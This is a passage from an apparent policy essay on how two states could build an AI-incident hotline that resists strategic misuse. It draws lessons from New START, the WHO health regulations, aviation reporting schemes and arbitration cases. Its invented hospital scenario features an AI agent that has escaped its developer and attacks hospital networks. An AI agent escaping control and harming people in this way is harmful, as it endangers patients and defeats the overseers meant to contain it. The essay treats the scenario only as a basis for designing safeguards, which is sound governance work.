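Much of the rest is speculation. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, suggested that the chip dispute might affect the AI talks. A week after the rule, China extended its pause on the mineral ban several days early, and a Chinese airline's subsidiary ordered 50 Boeing jets. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, thought the timing of the mineral announcement could have been a message to Trump, who had been lobbying for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, an opponent of chip controls. The article found no evidence that the moves were connected.

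The next AI session was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. By early December neither government appeared to have said whether the session had taken place. Even if it had not, that would not prove that China had called it off over the tariff. Chinese and American officials held the first meeting of their farm trade group in Beijing on the day of the tariff announcement, and the two governments have been weeks late with other meetings this year.

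Even if Beijing wanted to use the channel as leverage, the chip rule may be too valuable for Washington to concede. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. Under the suspension model, Washington would concede no more than it expects to lose if the channel closes. It would probably rather lose an untested channel than restore that much computing power. A threat to close the channel might still delay a smaller measure, such as sanctions on a single company.

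The two governments could also be linking these subjects in private. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 23 November whether Beijing was negotiating to buy less advanced American chips, its spokesman said only that China had already made its position on export controls clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Officials would be at least as discreet about a bargain involving the incident channel. Outsiders would have better evidence of a link if an official publicly made an AI meeting conditional on a chip licence, or if AI meetings repeatedly fell through after new restrictions.

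## Safeguards against strategic use

Most of these tactics are lawful, so a safeguard has to make them less rewarding or harder to disguise. Every safeguard sacrifices something, usually secrecy, speed or the goodwill of states that would rather not bind themselves. The evidence again comes mostly from outside AI, and although it often shows that a rule lasted through a difficult year, it seldom proves that the rule's design was the reason.

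### Keeping emergency duties in their own agreement

A government that wants to protest looks for some form of cooperation to suspend. If the duty to warn about runaway agents is in the same agreement as annual meetings and expert visits, the warnings may stop too. Putting that duty in a separate short agreement lets the government suspend the meetings and visits while still sending warnings.

Vladimir Putin suspended New START on 21 February 2023, but the Russian foreign ministry said the same day that Russia would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches (TASS). A separate 1988 agreement requires those notices. On 29 March Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov seemed to say the opposite, that "there won't be notifications at all" (Interfax, *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended*). He clarified a day later that the 1988 notices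 would continue (ClickOrlando, *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023)).

The duties written into New START were less effective. Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission for settling complaints the day before it was due to start in Cairo in November 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* notes that the rules required a session within 45 days of the requested date, and that Russia refused to set a new date. Russia also argued that American inspectors could help Ukraine attack the bases they visited, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

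The separate agreement may not be why Russia kept giving launch notices, though. The notices protect Russia too, because an unannounced test can look like an attack, while inspections reveal things it would rather hide. Russia also promised to respect New START's limits on weapons after suspending the treaty, so it could keep the parts it liked even within a single agreement. Separation had a clearer benefit when New START expired on 5 February 2026, as recorded in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), because the 1988 agreement has no end date.

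Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every 1 January. The latest exchange, on 1 January 2026, came less than eight months after their four days of fighting and was the 35th in a row, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). Other arrangements did not survive the same crisis, including the treaty by which the two countries share the Indus rivers, which India suspended in April 2025.

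The procedure India and Pakistan use to exchange lists of their nuclear facilities gives neither government much to bargain with. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes diplomats handing over the lists in Islamabad and New Delhi at the same time, so neither side has to go first. The date is fixed, and no official has to judge whether an event is serious enough to report. But the lists are secret and neither side can check the other's, so the 35 exchanges show that the routine is durable but provide little evidence that the lists are complete.

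A and B could copy the routine to update the names of duty officers, the keys for checking signatures and the emergency numbers of their AI developers, all of which go out of date. They could add a list of networks that no agent may enter, such as hospital networks, although a rival could also use that list to choose targets. This annual exchange would be easy to carry out, but it can't provide a warning at 02:30. For that, A and B would need an equivalent of the 1988 launch notices, kept separate from the AI dialogue and from trade.

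Separating warnings from other exchanges makes it safer for a state to suspend those exchanges, so it may suspend them more often.

### A question that A has to answer

Silence is the easiest tactic for a state that has had an incident, and it works best if only that state can start the process. The International Health Regulations let the WHO start it too. Under Article 9, the WHO may use reports from sources other than the state with the outbreak, including the press, doctors and other governments, as long as it first tries to verify them with that state. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to supply what information it has. If the state refuses the WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other governments what it knows. Amendments in force since September 2025 changed "may" to "should" in this last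 provision, as WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) shows.

The first days of Covid-19 tested these articles. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a statement about cases of "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and the WHO's news-scanning system picked up a separate report. On 1 and 2 January the WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information. It received some on 3 January and alerted all member states on 5 January, according to its timeline (WHO, 2020).

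China's information therefore arrived more than 24 hours after the first request, though an acknowledgement may have come sooner. But Michael Ryan, the WHO's emergencies director, said that states have 24 to 48 hours to verify an event and that the Chinese authorities had contacted the WHO immediately, the South China Morning Post reported.

So the process began without a notification from Beijing, and the official alert to the world came five days after a statement appeared on a city website. But a state that has to answer can still decide how much to say. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reports that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, while researchers elsewhere could not read a draft until 11 January. The panel concluded that the alert system was too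 slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

There is some evidence that the articles make governments generally more open. *Concealing Disease*, which analyses how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, finds that unwillingness contributes to late reports, so better laboratories alone won't solve the problem. Ge (2022) finds that reluctant states disclosed outbreaks more often once the WHO could publicise them without the states' confirmation. However, online news also grew greatly over the same years, which would have made concealment harder regardless of the WHO's powers.

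For AI, an equivalent of Article 9 would let a hospital, a cloud company or a developer's employee start the process. The source may need better protection than the health regulations offer, since the WHO must normally name its source and may keep it confidential only where this is "duly justified". An engineer at A's developer would not write to a hub on those terms. On a line between two states, no outside body can question A, so the deadline has to run from B's own inquiry. It must also be much shorter than under the health regulations. Allowing an hour for a person to acknowledge the inquiry and two for the first facts would leave B time before 08:00, but there is no evidence from the health regulations that governments can meet such limits.

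### Sparing the state that reports

On 25 November 2021 South African officials announced that their scientists had found a new variant of the coronavirus, which the WHO named Omicron a day later. Britain, the United States, Canada, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that introduced travel bans. Some bans came less than a day after the announcement, according to BusinessLIVE's *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant* (2021). South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). WHO officials had already warned that such bans could deter countries from reporting future variants, according to The Washington Times (2021).

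By early December 37 countries had found Omicron, and Britain alone had 143 known cases, according to Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. The American travel ban still lasted until the end of the month. But nobody knew at first how dangerous the variant was, and a few days' delay might have helped hospitals prepare. Even South Africa's foreign minister accepted that governments may take precautions. Despite the bans, South African scientists reported two more variants the following April. The case shows that honest reporting can harm the country that does it. It is reasonable to infer, though the case does not prove, that countries will conceal findings as a result.

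As a safeguard, the health regulations already require any government that goes further than the WHO advises, and seriously disrupts travel or trade, to send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. There is no penalty for ignoring the advice. *Provoking Barriers* finds that close to a quarter of states imposed restrictions against WHO recommendations during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. It argues that declaring an international emergency may itself provoke such restrictions.

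An AI agreement could go further. B might promise that for 14 days after a prompt notification it would restrict only the system involved, leaving the developer's other products and the rest of A's AI industry alone. In the earlier invented example, disclosure cost A $50m, and A would report only if the chance of exposure was above 60 per cent. Suppose this promise cuts the cost of disclosure to $20m, while a government caught hiding an incident still loses $80m. A then reports if

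2 + 80*q* > 20, or *q* > 0.225.

Protection and outside reports therefore work well together, since protection lowers the threshold and outside reports raise *q*. But protection requires B to give up some freedom to act just when its public is angry. B would want an exception for a developer that had caused the same harm before, and A would worry that B might interpret the exception too broadly.

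### What a notice may be used for

A sender's lawyers will hold back a warning if the recipient can later produce it in court. A recipient government might also use a notice to embarrass the sender, or pass the sender's technical answers to its own intelligence service. Rules on how recipients may use the information are meant to prevent this.

The simplest safeguard is a clause in the agreement stating that a notification does not admit liability. Governments like such clauses, as the settlements over the Soviet satellite and the Iranian airliner showed, although both settlements came years after the events. The notified state would lose little if the clause protected only the notice and not the facts, because it could still ask for the logs and base a claim on them.

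Aviation has long protected people who admit mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew and the controllers understood an approach clearance differently. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots hesitated to confess to an agency that could punish them. NASA has run the scheme since 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the regulator waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have filed about two million reports.

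Only part of this scheme would work for AI incidents. Removing a pilot's name makes a report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but anyone who reads about a model escaping from a large test can guess which of a few companies ran it. The scheme also excludes accidents and crimes, so it would not cover the hospital attack, which would be at least one of these. It is a better model for near misses. For accidents, American law has a rule closer to what A and B need. Nobody may use the safety board's report on an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but courts can hear the facts its investigators collected.

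Confidentiality is harder to enforce. Under Article 11 of the health regulations, the WHO generally keeps a state's notification from other states until the disease spreads, control measures are likely to fail or an emergency begins. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Independent Panel thought such steps were too slow compared with how fast information spreads online. The WHO also has no army or intelligence service to enforce confidentiality. If B promises to use A's answers only to repair its hospitals, A can't find out whether B's spies have read them too. It would be safer for engineers from a third country to examine the sensitive records and answer B's questions without handing over copies. This is slower, and B has to trust the engineers.

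### Other ways to get the same help

Backup routes are meant to make suspending the channel less useful as a threat. In the earlier invented example, B's expected loss from a six-month suspension fell from $5bn to $1bn when *r*, the share of the channel's value that the backups preserve, rose from 0 to 0.8. If suspending the channel costs A more than $1bn, A can no longer gain by using this threat to extract a concession from B.

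A second cable helps if a bulldozer cuts the first or an agent disables the terminal, but it will not raise *r* to 0.8 by itself, because A's officials can still decide not to answer. B therefore needs other sources for what A would have told it. Suppose half of the channel's value lies in getting the agent stopped, and B can call the developer directly to do that. Then *r* is 0.5 and the loss is $2.5bn. If warnings from other countries and log fingerprints stored in State C preserve another 30 per cent of the value, *r* rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to $1bn.

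OpenAI's direct contact with Australian agencies shows that companies can inform foreign governments without going through their own. It also shows how slow they can be when nobody has agreed on a contact address or a deadline. A's government may dislike such direct contact, because it loses control over what foreigners learn, and it could forbid its companies to reply. The company and its government may also give conflicting accounts. If the developer says at 04:00 that the agent has stopped and A's ministry says at 04:10 that it is still running, B needs a rule for which message to act on. It is safer for B to act on the more alarming message when deciding whether to block network addresses, but B should wait until the two agree before deciding on a strike.

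### Choosing mediators before anyone needs one

The surest way to stop a party from rejecting every investigator is to let an outsider choose when that party won't. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has such a rule for arbitration. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea in January 2013, China refused to take part or name an arbitrator. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea then appointed four of the five arbitrators, and they ruled largely for the Philippines in July 2016. China could not stop the case by staying away, but it has never accepted the ruling. Chinese officials also attacked the tribunal's president for being Japanese. To reduce the risk of similar objections, the parties should agree on who will have this power long before they need it.

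The same case shows why mediators and judges should disclose their interests. The panel's first presiding arbitrator stepped down because his wife was a Philippine national. This delayed the case by a few weeks in 2013, but if the conflict had emerged when the panel ruled in 2016, China might have used it to discredit the ruling. A mediator in an AI dispute should declare its investments in AI companies, its chip purchases and whatever it hopes to get from either side. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and a state can easily omit its political aims.

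Engineers should be chosen from a separate list and asked a narrow question. Under the Indus treaty, an independent engineer can decide technical differences about dams, and the World Bank appoints one if India and Pakistan can't agree on a choice. In 2005 it chose a Swiss professor, Raymond Lafitte, for a dispute over the Baglihar dam. He ruled in 2007, requiring some changes to India's design but accepting most of it, and both governments complied. The procedure was part of the treaty that India suspended in 2025, which is a reason to set up an AI panel under a separate agreement. Lafitte could examine drawings and the river, whereas an AI panel boycotted by one government would have only the other government's logs.

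Using two mediators can make them harder to pressure. It can also give each side a friendly mediator whose bad news it believes, an arrangement that Kydd's model supports. In the peace talks between Colombia and the FARC from 2012 to 2016, Norway and Cuba acted as guarantors, while the government chose Chile and the guerrillas chose Venezuela to accompany the talks. The talks produced an agreement, though the army's earlier gains probably mattered more than the choice of accompanying countries. For the hospital dispute, A and B could each name a state as mediator every January. If one mediator withdrew under pressure, the other could keep carrying messages. But two mediators take longer to agree on a text, and they may compete for credit.

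### A shared record, and a price for false reports

A government can deny receiving a question, or claim to have sent a warning that it never sent. Both sides should therefore hold identical signed and timestamped copies of every message. Such a record could also have helped the WHO, which published a chronology in April 2020 that did not make clear who had first alerted it to the Wuhan cases. Medical Xpress' *WHO says first alerted to virus by its office, not China* (2020) reports that the WHO updated the chronology weeks later to say that its own office in China had alerted it. By then the American president was accusing the WHO of being too easy on Beijing.

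Keeping a record is not enough to deter states from lying. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, and a member that abuses this right may have to pay for the inspection. No member is known to have demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997. The penalty may have deterred false accusations, but governments may also have feared retaliation or an inspection that found nothing. An AI agreement should avoid penalising honest mistakes, because a state reporting an incident in the middle of the night will often be wrong. The agreement could charge only states that fabricated evidence or refused to show any.

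A joint review after each use would reveal patterns, such as a state whose reports never prove accurate or whose answers always arrive just after a deadline. The American and Soviet navies' yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement led to practical changes. Reviews of the International Health Regulations have a poorer record. The Independent Panel found that 11 panels and commissions had published 16 reports on pandemic preparedness between 2011 and the start of Covid-19, and that governments had carried out few of their recommendations. A committee that the WHO convened in September 2020 to review the regulations (WHO's *Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations (2005)*) made 40 more recommendations. The next major amendments took effect five years after the committee first met. AI systems change too fast for such a delay, so A and B should give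 their review a short deadline, say 60 days, and let the duty officers change forms and telephone numbers without a new treaty.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Secrecy makes governments and developers more willing to talk, but it also hides their failures from the people harmed by them. Delayed publication can ease this conflict. Two governments could keep the contents of a notice secret during the emergency, announce within a week that one of them had sent it, and publish a report after 90 days that omits details an attacker could use. The WHO similarly posts an average of about ten notices a month on a system that only governments can read and publishes about five outbreak reports, according to figures from PAHO (2023), its regional office for the Americas. However, a delay could protect a minister who mishandled the incident until after an election, so the publication deadline should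 not depend on that minister's consent.

States can refuse to join an agreement that imposes automatic duties. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations in July 2025, citing its right to make its own health policy. The strictest AI agreement may therefore protect fewer hospitals than a looser one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that members of a strict agreement report 90 per cent of serious incidents but host only 30 per cent of the dangerous agents. The agreement then covers 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent of incidents. A looser agreement whose members report 50 per cent of incidents and host 80 per cent of the agents covers 40 per cent. A sensible compromise is to make a few light duties compulsory, such as staffing a desk and acknowledging messages, and put inspections and default appointments in an optional protocol, although the states most likely to exploit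 the channel will probably decline the protocol.

Outside reports bring false alarms. According to PAHO, the WHO scans about 60,000 pieces of information in an average month, finds 1,000 relevant signals and ends up with 35 new events. Suppose an AI hub also receives 1,000 signals a month, of which 35 are real. Its first check correctly flags 95 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The hub raises about 81 alarms, of which 33, or 41 per cent, are real. If it waits for a second, equally accurate and fully independent source to confirm each alarm, it raises 34 alarms, of which 93 per cent are real. But it loses time and misses between three and four real incidents instead of two.

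The hub should therefore ask a state about a reported incident when it has one source, but wait for a second before issuing a worldwide warning. An attacker could use a language model to invent both sources, so the second should be hard to fake remotely, such as a phone call to a hospital that the hub's staff already know. Health officials seldom receive deliberately false outbreak reports, so their success at filtering may not carry over to AI.

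### Eight tactics and their answers

| Tactic | Safeguard | Best evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending talks in protest | Separate agreement for warnings | Russia kept its launch notices in 2023; India and Pakistan exchanged lists in January 2026 | A state may keep only the duties it likes anyway |
| Staying silent | Outside reports and a deadline for replies | China answered the WHO within days in January 2020 | The answer can be incomplete |
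| Punishing an honest reporter | Limits on trade and product bans | The Omicron bans show the need, but no limit has clearly worked | Public anger, and no penalty for breaking the rule |
| Using a notice against its sender | No admission of liability; protected reports | Aviation's two million reports | AI developers are easy to identify, and spies ignore limits on use |
| Selling access during a crisis | Backup routes to the developer and other states | OpenAI wrote directly to Australian agencies | A can forbid its companies to answer |
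| Blocking investigators | An outsider appoints them by default | South China Sea case; Baglihar dam | The blocking state can withhold evidence or reject the result |
| Pressing the mediator | Two mediators, and disclosure of interests | Colombia's talks, where other causes mattered too | Both mediators may depend on the same power |
| Filing false reports | Shared record, review and costs for proven abuse | Incidents at Sea reviews; rules on chemical inspections that nobody has used | Penalties may also deter honest reports |

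### The hospital night, twice

In both versions of the hospital example, an AI agent has accidentally escaped from a developer in State A, and an official in A sees a chance to get rid of State B's tariff complaint. In the version without safeguards, A and B have a communication line but have not agreed on a desk, a deadline or a backup.

| Time | Without the safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
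| 02:30 | B leaves a message at A's foreign ministry. | B sends an agreed inquiry form to A's duty desk and copies it to State C. It also sends the name of a file its defenders have planted to every developer on the January list. |
| 03:00 | A's official hints that help would come faster if B dropped the complaint. | The official says the same thing, and B enters it in the shared record. |
| 03:20 | The agent is still running, and its developer hasn't noticed. | The developer finds the file name in its logs, stops the agent and tells both governments. |
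| 05:00 | A says that it is investigating. Its lawyers want to see any text that might admit fault. | A sends a notice that B cannot use as an admission, with a list of stolen passwords. |
| 06:30 | C offers to help, but A objects to its links with B. | C's engineers confirm that the developer's log matches the fingerprints in their archive. |
| 08:00 | B's cabinet has a denial and no evidence. | B's cabinet has the logs, and a panel that an outsider will complete if A delays. |

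Even if A's official still wants to exploit the incident, the safeguards leave him little to bargain with, because the agent has stopped by 03:20. They also change what the cabinet can conclude. On the earlier invented figures, good log evidence lowers B's estimate of the probability of a deliberate attack from 30 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If B has no such evidence by 08:00, the estimate rises to 39 per cent, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to strike.

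If A's intelligence service did send the agent, B gets no honest help with or without the safeguards. With them, however, B can infer more from A's silence, because an honest state could probably have produced the logs by 08:00. This makes lying harder, but it endangers an innocent A whose logging system broke down that night. B's cabinet should therefore treat a missed deadline as a reason to isolate the hospitals' networks and keep asking, since both are sensible whoever is to blame.

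A's government could still prevent much of what the second column describes by ordering its developers at 02:45 not to answer foreigners. The agent might then run until A chose to stop it, and B's hospitals would have to use paper records and disconnected scanners. But the same companies would have answered within minutes in every drill, so by 03:30 B would have good reason to suspect that somebody had told them not to answer.
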